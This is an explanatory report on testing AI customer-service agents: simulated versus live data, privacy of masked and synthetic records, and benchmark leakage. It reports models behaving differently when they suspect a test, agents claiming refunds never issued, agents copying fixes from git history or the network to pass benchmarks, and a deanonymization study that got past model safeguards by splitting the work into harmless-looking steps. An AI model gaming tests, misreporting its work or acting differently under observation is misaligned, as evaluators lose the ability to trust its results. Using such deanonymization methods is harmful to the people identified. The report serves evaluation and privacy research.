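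All seven models did worse, by 6.4 points on average. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, though it was within a point of the model it displaced both times. The researchers also changed each part of a request separately. Casual wording made almost no difference to bug fixes, but leaving out the program's expected behavior lowered the success rate by 8 points. Testers who invent customer complaints may therefore learn more by leaving out the details that customers leave out than by making the wording chattier. The researchers did not test the strongest models of 2026, and the agents could not ask questions. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) allows conversation with a simulated user who reveals the requirements gradually, and the strongest models solved roughly half as many tasks this way as when they received the full description at once.

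METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared human review with automatic tests on the same SWE-bench tasks. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI agents, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these, so METR scaled the agents' results by that figure. After this adjustment, the share of agent changes the maintainers would accept was still about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the automatic tests.

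The reviewers rejected some changes for poor code quality and others because the code did not solve the problem. METR points out that human programmers can normally revise a rejected change, but the agents could not. The newest model it tested dates from 2025. An automatic check of the refund agent's work could be too lenient in the same way, for example if it confirmed the $35 but ignored a rude message to the customer.

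### The missing trials

All of these studies replaced the customer, the request or the grader. None ran an agent on both a company's live records and a masked or generated version of them, with the same tasks and grading. There are no paired trials on the question that divides advocates of copies from advocates of synthetic data.

*WebChoreArena* (2025) tested three models on tedious chores in a set of simulated websites and on 70 chores on real ones. GPT-5 scored 48.3% in simulation and 31.4% on the real sites, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8% and 24.3%, and GPT-4o scored 3.4% and 5.7%. The models ranked in the same order on both, but the chores were different, so some of the gap may reflect harder chores. The researchers prefer simulation for regular testing because real sites change often and many block agents. *Position* (2026), an argument against current coding benchmarks, cites figures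 for 456,000 code changes that agents submitted to real projects. The projects accepted between 35% and 64% of them, while headline benchmark scores exceed 70%, though on different tasks.

The 2026 paper *ClawsBench* tests agents on imitations of five office services and acknowledges that its researchers can't confirm that simpler imitations would have given different scores. *MCP-Persona* and *Gecko* checked their simulated tools by comparing the tools' responses or a judge's verdicts, not how often agents succeeded.

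Paired trials are expensive, and roboticists have looked for ways to need fewer of them. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SureSim, a method that combines many simulated runs with a few tasks run both in simulation and on a real robot. The paired tasks show how far the simulation is off, and the many simulated runs then make the corrected estimate more precise. This helps only if the simulation predicts which real tasks will succeed. For the lamp shop, the correlation between the two sets of results is

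ρ = (0.58 − 0.80 × 0.65) / √(0.80 × 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.35) ≈ 0.31

where 0.58 is the share of tasks that passed in both places and 0.80 and 0.65 are the two pass rates. At best, unlimited simulated runs reduce the variance of the estimate by a factor of 1 − ρ², or 0.90. The 100 real trials become worth about 111. If the stand-in and the real system had disagreed on only ten tasks, with nine passing only in the stand-in and one only in the real system, ρ would be 0.78 and the same 100 trials would be worth about 257. A shop therefore can't tell how much its simulated tests are worth until it has run some real ones.

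Zhou, Sun and colleagues make a similar proposal for simulated customers. They suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

### When the model suspects a test

A stand-in can also mislead because the model recognises it. Say the refund agent claims refunds it never issued in 4% of conversations when it believes the customer is real, and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test half the time, the measured rate is

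0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 4% = 2.5%

and the shop will see 4% after release. Suspicion could also push the rate up, if the model takes less care over money it believes is imaginary.

Safety researchers have tried to make tests harder for models to recognise. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses Petri, Anthropic's tool for inventing test scenarios, in which an auditor model plays the user and the tools. The paper's method, DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness), runs the tested model inside the software that people use for coding agents, such as Claude Code, with the real instructions, tool descriptions and reminders. DISH intercepts the messages going in and out, so the scenario is still invented.

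Like OpenAI, the researchers measured realism by having a judge compare a test transcript with a real one, but their judge was the tested model itself. On 24 coding scenarios, DISH increased how often the judge rated the test transcript as the more realistic of the two, from 9% to 21% of pairs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for three other models were too small to distinguish from chance. DISH did not much change how often the models remarked that they were being tested.

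DISH worked better when combined with a technique in which a copy of the tested model criticises each of the auditor's planned messages and picks the most natural version. The combination cut Claude Opus 4.7's score for voiced awareness to 0.01, from 0.31 with DISH alone. But in tests that started from the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions, with either technique used alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 picked the test as the more realistic less than 20% of the time.

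More realistic tests also changed what the models did. Under the criticism technique, GPT-5.5 was less inclined to take drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, because realistic scenarios seldom provoked them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often complied with harmful requests hidden in routine work, which it had refused when the test stated the harm openly. Some of this change occurred because the scenarios drifted from their original purpose as they became more natural. The researchers did not compare the new rates with rates in real use, so they can't say which version of the test was closer to real use. OpenAI made that comparison for its replays.

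LURE (live-usage replay evaluations), a method by Igor Ivanov and David Demitri Africa, takes real agent sessions and adds a test prompt at the end. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that this comes close to the realism of genuine conversations. The lamp shop could replay a conversation about a broken lamp and then have the customer ask for a refund on somebody else's order. Unlike OpenAI's replays, which only continue what customers wrote, LURE lets a tester examine a rare situation on purpose. But the tester invents the last message, and the method can't show how often customers would send one like it.

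### What companies report

Surveys give a rougher estimate of how often tests mislead. The technology news site VentureBeat regularly polls companies about their agents. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) reports that, within the past 12 months, roughly 42% to 52% of companies that test before release have shipped an agent or language-model feature that passed internal tests and later failed in production.

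In a June 2026 poll of 157 respondents at companies with at least 100 employees, half reported that an agent or feature had passed their tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. A quarter reported more than one. In an October poll, 42% of those who test before release reported failures that slipped past testing, and about half of these reached customers. That would be about 21%, far below June's figure, but the polls worded their questions differently, which could explain the drop. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*, an article on the June poll, cautions that the respondents chose to take part and that the results are directional. VentureBeat (2026) adds that only one respondent in 20 fully trusts automated testing, and that the most common complaint is that test results don't match real outcomes.

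Such figures count companies, not agents, so they can't show how often a passing agent fails. If a company released 20 agents and each had a 3% chance of failing in this way, it would have a 46% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.97²⁰). About half of companies could therefore report a failure even if their tests were right about nearly every agent.

The communications company Sinch surveyed 2,527 executives in January. IT Brew's *AI customer communications agents have a governance problem* reports that 74% had withdrawn or cancelled a customer-facing agent because of a governance failure, most often the exposure of personal data. The survey question did not cover whether the agent had passed tests first, and Sinch sells services for running such agents.

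### Trials on real customers

Besides using copies, generated companies and replays, a company can test an agent with an A/B test, in which a new version handles part of the real traffic while the old version handles the rest. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reports that Datadog, which sells monitoring software, now lets engineering teams compare versions of an agent this way.

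The shop could introduce a new refund agent in stages:

1. The new version receives copies of real requests and drafts its actions, but only the old version's refunds go through.
2. It handles 5% of customers, with a limit on the size of refund it can issue. Each customer stays with one version.
3. The shop compares correct refunds, complaints and cases that staff had to take over. If the new version holds up, its share rises to 25% and then to all customers. If it does badly, the shop switches back.

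The data needs no masking, the tools are real, and the customers really want their money. The main cost is that some of them get worse service while the shop finds out. Suppose the old version handles 90% of requests correctly and the new one only 85%. The number of customers the new version must serve before the shop has an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

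n = 7.84 × [0.85 × 0.15 + (0.90 × 0.10) / 19] / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 415

where 19 is the number of customers on the old version for each one on the new version. With 1,000 requests a day, 5% is 50 customers, so the trial takes a little over eight days. About 21 more customers get a wrong result than would have with the old version. A larger share of traffic would give the answer sooner but expose more people each day to a version that might be much worse than anyone expected.

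Rare faults can still go undetected. If the new version sends one refund in 1,000 to the wrong person, there is about a 66% chance that none of the 415 customers will be affected. The shop also doesn't have known correct answers for real requests, so employees have to review a sample of refunds from both versions, ideally without knowing which version issued them.

Unlike a fixed test, a live trial includes changes in what customers ask. Once an agent handles simple refunds well, people may bring it harder problems, and its success rate could fall even though it is the better agent. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows when a ranking from a fixed set of requests must match the ranking from a live A/B test. The guarantee depends on how each model changes the mix of requests, which a fixed test can't measure. If a company can't justify an assumption about those changes, the paper recommends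 a live experiment. Even then, an eight-day trial would miss habits that customers take months to form.

A staged trial limits harm only if the company can stop it quickly. Monte Carlo, which sells monitoring tools, surveyed 260 leaders and engineers for *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026), and 36% said they could not disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes. Switching the refund agent back to the old version would stop further mistakes, but the shop would still have to recover any money already paid out.

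## What masked and synthetic records still reveal about people

A staged release uses records that the shop handles every day. Tests before release need separate data, which many more people may handle, including contractors and staff at AI companies. How the shop produced that data determines what these people can learn about a customer.

A masked copy still has one row for each real customer, so someone may work out whom a row describes, which is called re-identification. A trained generator learns the patterns in real records and produces new ones, so its synthetic data has no such rows. But it can memorise the records of unusual people, and its output may then reveal that a certain person was in the training data. Data that a program builds for a fictional company from a specification alone carries neither risk, because no customer's record went into it. Real names can still appear, as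 those of real artists did in SynthCorp's music shop, but with invented histories.

Testers can't tell from the word "synthetic" which risk applies. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, had a language model invent 822 interviews about people's work using facts from web pages about real people. The best agents named the real person behind almost half of them. A company that has a language model rewrite its old support tickets produces the same kind of data and should protect it like a masked copy.

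### Picking one customer out of a masked copy

Masking can turn Maria Keller into Joan Whitlock and leave her order history as it was. Suppose her neighbour knows that she bought two lamps on 20 May and used a $10 voucher. If 1 order in 200 is for two lamps, 1 in 50 uses that voucher and 1 in 300 falls on any given day, and the three are unrelated, the number of other orders in a copy of 100,000 that match by chance is about

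100,000 / (200 × 50 × 300) ≈ 0.03

The one matching order is almost certainly Maria's. The neighbour can now read the rest of her account, including complaints she never mentioned to anyone. If the shop had moved her dates by an unknown number of days, the neighbour couldn't have used the date, and about ten other orders would have matched too, leaving about a 1 in 11 chance of picking hers.

*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes a way to check documents for re-identification risk before release. In its example, a hospital wants to release summaries of patients' cases. A simulated attacker uses language models to extract clues from each summary and ranks the people in a database by how well they match. The audit then gives a shortlist that contains the real patient with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. If the shortlist has only three people, the hospital withholds the summary or redacts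 more of it. According to the paper, Ontario's privacy commissioner has used 0.09 as a threshold for this risk. The result depends on what the simulated attacker knows, so the audit may understate the risk from someone who knows more, such as a neighbour.

### What language models recover from masked text

Support tickets and chat messages are harder to mask than table columns. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), two standard tools found 75.9% and 80.1% of the identifying details in children's cancer notes from a Texas hospital. If the better tool caught each detail independently, it would find every detail in a note containing five only about a third of the time (0.801⁵ ≈ 0.33). Language models did better on these notes, although their lead shrank on a second set.

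Even with every name removed, the other details in a record can identify a person. Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about AI at work in December 2025, after redacting some details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. An agent with web search traced six of them to particular publications. Some were theses, which have a single author and so identify the scientist. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. The models' safeguards did not prevent this, because Li split the work into steps that looked harmless. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

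Li could confirm the matches only by reading the papers. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) could check identities because they studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and account handles, and gave the summary to an agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues note that people who publicly link their accounts are easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous, so the 67% is probably too high for most users.

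People are easier to identify when there is more of their text to match. In another of their experiments, a program tried to match Reddit users' comments in one film forum with the same users' comments in others. When set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. By analogy, a customer who has written to the shop for ten years is at greater risk of being identified than someone who bought one lamp.

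Wen and Li tested whether masking helps, using 822 people whose identities were known because they had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users answer questions about their lives. The five strongest of 15 set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of the people. Without web search, three models with downloadable weights identified 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training. Cutting a test off from the internet therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it.

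For the masking test, Wen and Li chose 143 interviews that at least one of 12 set-ups had already solved. They tried several defences:

| Defence | Characters changed | Average success of the 12 set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and similar details | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| The same masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Removing passages that a model trained on earlier attacks marked as risky | 2.64% | 35.1% |
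| Replacing personal details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After ordinary masking, at least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of these interviews. The sample left out interviews in which no set-up could identify the person before masking, so this rate does not apply to masked text in general. It does show that masking achieves little once a text is identifiable. A combination of ordinary phrases, such as a job, a project and a length of time, usually identifies the person, whereas masking software looks for names. False details worked better, but some models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details also damage a test, since the refund agent needs the true reason for the complaint.

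All three studies involved people with a public trail. Many lamp buyers have none, and a ticket containing only "arrived broken" identifies nobody. A customer who explains that she needs the lamp for the opening of her pottery studio on Saturday is much easier to find. A shop with thousands of tickets can't know in advance which ones contain details like these.

### The distance test for trained generators

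With a trained generator, the obvious worry is that it has copied some of its training records. Developers commonly check this with the distance to closest record (DCR). For a synthetic record s and a set T of real training records,

DCR(s) = min dist(s, x) over all x in T

where dist usually adds up the differences in the numeric columns and one point for each category that differs. The developer also holds back some real records that the generator never sees and measures how far these are from the training records. The data passes if

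Q₅(synthetic) ≥ Q₅(held back)

where Q₅ is the distance that 5% of the records fall below. Suppose the value is 0.31 for the shop's synthetic customers and 0.28 for the held-back ones. The synthetic customers are then no closer to the training data than other real customers are, and the developer concludes that the generator has not copied anyone.

The test is easy to run, and companies that sell synthetic data use it. But it measures the dataset as a whole, so a generator that exposes one customer in a thousand can easily pass.

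### Membership inference

A membership inference attack instead tests one person at a time. Say an attacker has Maria Keller's record and wants to know whether the shop trained its generator on it. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, used an attack that works as follows:

1. The attacker collects similar customers' records from another source, without Maria's.
2. They draw 1,000 training sets from these records and add Maria's record to half of them.
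3. They train a copy of the generator on each set and have it produce a synthetic dataset.
4. In each synthetic dataset, they count the records that match Maria's on random combinations of columns, such as postcode and product.
5. A classifier learns from these counts to tell the datasets made with Maria's record from those made without it.
6. The attacker runs the classifier on the data that the shop released.

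The usual measure of the attack is the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that the classifier scores a dataset made with Maria's record higher than one made without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

Yao, Krčo and colleagues used three older kinds of generator on three public datasets to produce more than 10,000 synthetic datasets. In seven of the nine combinations, every dataset passed the distance test and two similar tests. In the worst, 12% failed. Yet the attack reached an AUC above 0.8 for some people in the data, and it worked as well on the datasets that passed as on the full set. Every dataset from two newer generators also passed, but for most of them, attackers who saw only the synthetic data could pick out more than 5% of the training records with no false alarms.

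The distance test fails for the most exposed person in a public sample of the 1994 US census, whose record is the only one that gives "Holland-Netherlands" as the country of birth. That country appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets when the generator was trained on this record, and in none when it wasn't. The distance test missed the leak because the synthetic people from Holland were otherwise unlike the real one. If the lamp shop has one customer in Greenland, any synthetic order from Greenland would reveal that the generator was trained on that customer's data.

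In most of these experiments, the researchers attacked only the 100 people who looked most vulnerable, which could exaggerate the danger. To check, they attacked all 1,000 people in one training set, and the AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 of them and at least 0.6 for 200. These results address the concern, but only for one generator and one dataset.

*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) reports three rounds of voting by 13 specialists in privacy measurement, who also agreed that nobody should report privacy using only similarity measures such as the distance test. They agreed that testers should measure the risk for all records, not just a vulnerable few, but remained uncertain about a proposed threshold for membership attacks. A team that drops the distance test therefore has no accepted threshold to use in its place.

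### Better data leaks more

*Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran a larger comparison with a weaker attacker, who has the synthetic data and some similar real records but doesn't know which generator made the data. It tested nine generators on 48 datasets with a collection of membership attacks and kept the best attack's result each time. The generators that produced the best data also leaked the most. RealTabFormer, one of the top two for data quality, had an average AUC of 0.594, compared with 0.536 for the most private generator. Leakage also tended to be higher with small training sets.

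Averages this close to 0.5 are reassuring for most people in most datasets. They may be slightly too high, because the best result from many attacks will often be above 0.5 by luck. But averages don't show the few people who are exposed. The best attack on RealTabFormer's data identified 5.3% of the training records on average with no false alarms.

The threat also varies widely between datasets. Pathak, Basak and Jana (2026), in *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators*, measured the distance from each real person's record to the nearest synthetic one and compared people inside and outside the training data. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On Texas hospital records, their attack was right 97.5% of the time for one generator and 50.5% for another. On UK census records, it did no better than guessing for four of the six generators.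 The attack assumes access to the real training data, so it suits an owner who wants to audit a dataset before release.

Knowing that someone is in a dataset may tell an attacker little. The attacker must already know most of Maria's record and learns only that she shops for lamps. In a more serious example from Ward and colleagues, an insurer learns of an applicant's diagnosis by finding that the applicant was in a hospital's cancer dataset. Finding someone in a lender's records of unpaid debts would likewise reveal the debt.

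The records most useful for testing agents are also the easiest to trace to a person. Testers want data that includes unusual cases, such as a customer with two accounts and a voucher from a cancelled order. If a generator reproduces that customer's record faithfully, it may reveal who she is, as it did with the person from Holland.

### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy puts a limit on what any attack can learn, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A generator M, including the training that produced it, is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible outputs,

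P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

In other words, including Maria can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. The smaller ε is, the stronger the protection.

This limits membership attacks directly. An attacker who thinks there is a 50% chance that Maria was in the data starts with odds of 1 to 1. Seeing the output can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 1 that is about 2.72, and

2.72 / (1 + 2.72) ≈ 73%

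so the attacker can never be more than about 73% sure. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 52.5%, at ε = 5 it is 99.3%, and at ε = 10 it is above 99.99%. The guarantee at 5 or 10 rules out almost nothing, which fits the view of Pilgram's panel that ε is only a useful measure of privacy when it is close to 0. The shop must also check what the guarantee covers. If it protects one order at ε = 1 and Maria has placed five, the limit for her as a customer is the one for ε = 5.

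Differential privacy makes the data less accurate. A standard way to publish a count is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε, provided that each customer can change the count by at most one. At ε = 1, a true total of 12 broken lamps in May might come out as 11 or 13, which hardly matters. But a generator has to learn many such totals. If it learns 100 and one customer could affect all of them, each total gets a hundredth of the ε and an average error of 100. An unusual refund that occurs five times in 10,000 would disappear in the noise. Because the generator's output could not depend strongly on any one customer, it would seldom contain the rare cases that make real records worth copying.

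Differentially private generators can also protect people less in practice than in theory. Ward and colleagues tested one of them, PATE-GAN, at ε = 1. On the ten datasets where attacks worked best, they identified 19% of the training records with no false alarms. At ε = 1, an attack's success rate should be at most 2.72 times its false alarm rate, plus a tiny allowance that many methods add, so an attack that never raises a false alarm should identify almost nobody. The test may have included too few people outside the training data for false alarms to appear. With 50 such people, seeing none is still consistent with a true false alarm rate of about 6%, which would allow a success rate of 16%. The software may also have failed to deliver the stated guarantee, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. In tests by Pathak and colleagues, another differentially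 private generator was the most robust of six overall, but the attack was still right 71% of the time on the Texas hospital records.

### One record in one test run

Protecting the database is only part of the job, because an agent copies what it reads. A masked customer record might travel through a test of the refund agent like this:

1. The customer's complaint goes into the agent's first prompt.
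2. The agent looks up the customer. The tool returns her whole account, with her address, past orders and support notes, although the task needs only one order and its delivery date.
3. The test software sends the result to the company that runs the model. It usually sends the whole conversation again at every later step, so in a trial with 27 tool calls, the average in PhysicianBench, a record from the second call goes out about 25 times.
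4. The software saves a transcript. With 100 tasks and 20 trials of each, the shop has 2,000 of them.
5. A grader, often another company's language model, reads the transcript.
6. A monitoring service keeps its own copy, and an engineer may later export it to build the next test.

Sentry's *Build AI agent evals from production conversations*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring software, explains how to turn customers' conversations into test data. By default, Sentry's software records what users type and what the agent answers. The guide advises developers to turn this off only where the agent handles sensitive data, but almost every conversation with a support agent is sensitive. One command exports up to 1,000 conversations, and a short script loads them into a testing service run by another company. The script drops empty conversations and the developer's own tests but copies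 each customer's first message unchanged.

The shop can limit the lookup tool to returning only the fields that the task needs. The shop's contract with the model company can forbid the company to store the data or train on it, as in the Texas hospital study, where the company running the language models kept neither the prompts nor the outputs. The shop can also give every transcript a deletion date.

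Telling the agent to respect privacy is a weaker measure because the agent may still find a name that it declines to give. When Wen and Li added such an instruction to their tests, the average success rate at identifying people fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, a larger drop than any change to the text produced. But in 37% of the runs where the model declined to name the person, the name had already appeared in its search results. If the refund agent can search the web, its transcripts may contain a name that the masked database left out.

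### When a copy counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous data. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted draft guidance on that boundary, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which is meant to replace an opinion from 2014. The consultation ran until 30 October, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), and the text may still change.

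The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation follow a recent ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. According to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. The lamp shop holds the original records and the secret key behind the false names, so the masked copy is still personal data for the shop. The copy might be anonymous for a contractor who receives nothing else.

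That argument is weaker than it was a year ago. The draft also adds a test for re-identification by inference, according to *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026), from the trade publication PPC Land. When an agent can search for a person for less than $5, a contractor can hardly argue that identification would take too much effort, at least for tickets full of personal detail. The shop would be safer treating the masked copy as pseudonymised data, which is still personal data under EU law. *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025) describes the separate draft guidelines on pseudonymised data that the EDPB published in January 2025.

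The UK regulator asks whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone. Such an intruder is reasonably competent, has no special knowledge, and uses public sources such as the internet. Li's method needed little more than such an intruder would have.

The US federal health privacy rule, HIPAA, gives hospitals two ways to de-identify records. They can remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, such as names, phone numbers and exact dates, as long as they do not actually know that the rest could identify the patient. Or a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. The first method is easier to check, but its list was written with names and numbers in mind, and Wen and Li's results suggest that ordinary description can identify people too. For notes that contain a patient's life story, the expert method protects patients better if the expert tests the text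 with a current language model.

A fictional company built from a specification avoids most of these questions because its records aren't about real people. If the shop used a trained generator instead, it would have to show that attackers can't learn about the people in the training data, and passing a distance test is poor evidence of that.

### A test database that nobody deleted

If the copy is personal data, the shop needs a lawful reason to make it and a date for deleting it. The Court of Justice of the EU addressed both points in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), a case about a test database.

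After a server failure in April 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to find and correct the errors. It forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker" told Digi that he had gained access to the data of about 322,000 people, and sent it a line from the test database as proof. Digi deleted the database and reported the breach. The Hungarian regulator fined it 100 million forints, about €248,000. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the regulator believed that the failure to delete the copy had directly allowed the breach.

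The Court held that a company may copy customer data for tests if this is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. It saw a close link between the tests and that purpose in Digi's case, since errors in the database could disrupt the service that customers were paying for, and customers could reasonably expect the company to correct them. It left the final decision to the Hungarian court.

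Testing a refund agent is a less certain case. If the shop already uses the agent and wants to find out why it pays some customers twice, the link is as close as Digi's. If the shop is deciding whether to replace its support staff, customers might not expect it to use their messages for that. The Court also requires companies to consider the data's sensitivity, the possible consequences for customers and the safeguards in place. Masking is a safeguard, so it counts in the shop's favour even though it doesn't make the data anonymous.

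The Court held that a company may not store a test database for longer than the tests and corrections require, and Digi's explanation that it had overlooked the copy made no difference. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep one frozen copy for comparing every future version of an agent, because that purpose has no natural end. The shop could set a review date and explain each time why it still needs the copy, or it could run its long-term comparisons on a fictional company's data. It would also have to delete the transcripts, which contain the same customers' data. A shop that deleted the copy but kept 2,000 transcripts could end up in Digi's position.

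## How test data can give away the answers

Even a well-masked copy may contain a support note saying that the shop refunded the $35. Answers like this get into test data in several ways, and preventing one often doesn't prevent the others.

### A copy taken too late

Suppose the customer reports her broken lamp on a Tuesday. An employee refunds her on Wednesday, and on Friday a tester copies the shop's systems and builds a task from her complaint. The agent then receives Tuesday's message along with billing records that already show a $35 refund. If the agent repeats that figure, the tester can't tell whether it can split the voucher. A more careful agent may tell the customer that the shop has already paid her, and the grader, which checks for a new refund, will fail it.

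Deleting the refund from the billing copy doesn't solve this. The ticket is still closed, the order still has the status "part refunded", and the stock table lists one more damaged lamp than it did on Tuesday.

SWE-bench had this fault. The test software set the code back to the moment before developers fixed each bug, but the git history still contained later changes. In 2025, users found that agents were searching the whole history for the fix and copying it. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model, confirms that the official test environments had not properly deleted the fixes. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post from the coding-tool company Cursor, that SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later changes.

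The AI company Poolside noticed the problem when the score of a model in training jumped by 20% over a weekend. The new score, about 64% on Scale AI's harder set of tasks, SWE-Bench Pro, would have put the model first on the leaderboard. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) traces the jump to fixes in the git history and reports the same weakness in three other coding benchmarks.

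### Cutting every system at the task's date

The tester could set every system back to Tuesday. Forecasting researchers do something similar when they ask a model to predict events that have already happened and limit its web searches to pages from before the question opened. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the date filters of two search engines on about 390 such questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. With Google, at least one page revealed major facts from after the question opened for 71% of the questions, and the answer itself for 41%. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

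To measure the effect, they used the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25. On 93 questions, a model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks. The researchers had chosen questions for which the search had turned up the answer, so the gain over a whole test would be smaller.

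Later facts got past the filters in four ways, and each could also happen in the shop's records:

| On the web | In the shop |
|---|---|
| A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023 | A customer record from last year has a "last refund" field that changed on Wednesday |
| A 2016 article had a "related articles" box with news from 2023 | The support desk shows recent activity beside an old ticket |
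| A page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023 | A data import stamped Wednesday's note with Monday's date |
| A timeline of US-Iran conflict ran to 2025 and listed no war | Unanswered tickets get a reminder after two days, and this one has none |

Older questions leaked more, with about 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 containing later information, compared with 27% for 2025. The order of search results can also reveal later events. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022 mostly returned articles about conflict in the Middle East. A support desk that ranks tickets by how often staff opened them would have a similar problem.

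The software also has to match the date. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for handling data files. The test environment contained a newer jq without the bug, so the agent couldn't reproduce it. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

El Lahib and colleagues recommend using copies of web pages saved at the time, though they did not test this. For the shop, this would mean copying its systems on Tuesday. But the shop can't know on Tuesday which complaints will make good tests, so it would have to copy everything every night and keep the copies for a while. After the Digi ruling, that is hard to justify for personal data. The alternative is for the shop to rebuild Tuesday's state from a log of changes, but the log would also have to cover search indexes and activity lists.

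### Tests that models saw in training

Cutting the records does not remove what a model learned in training. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) therefore separates the date at which a task is set from the date the model's training data ends. A forecasting question is clean only if its outcome came after the training data ends. If the lamp's maker publicly announced a recall on Thursday, a model trained a year later may use that information when it handles Tuesday's complaint. Stated training cutoffs are only a rough guide. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) searched the training data of the open model OLMo-2 and found that its texts from the US central bank's rate-setting committee stopped a year before the model's stated cutoff.

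The problem is worse for public benchmarks, because both the tasks and their answers are online. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about 500 tasks that engineers had checked by hand. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given little more than its ID. These examples prove that all three had seen some of the tasks, but they don't show how much this raised the models' scores.

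*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) gave models what should have been too little information to find the files to edit, yet Claude models were about six times better at finding them on SWE-bench Verified than on comparison tasks. The lamp shop could check for any kind of leak in a similar way, by hiding the lamp's price and asking the agent for the refund. If the agent still answers $35, either the model remembers the case or some other record reveals the amount.

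OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. Scale Labs explains that the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro come from code whose licences require anyone who reuses it to share their work on the same terms, which may discourage AI companies from training on it. Other tasks come from start-ups' private code. OpenAI found far less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation because about 30% of the tasks had faulty tests or descriptions, as its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains.

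Test makers can also keep issuing new tasks. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a program that continually collects tasks from public projects, so the latest ones are newer than the models being tested. Each batch stays clean only until developers train the next model on it. New tasks give little protection if the agent has internet access. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents, reports that 11 of 19 full scores on SWE-rebench V2, a later version, came from fetching material from the network.

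For a generated company, the tester can change the seed, but a model may still recognise the templates.

### What earlier runs leave behind

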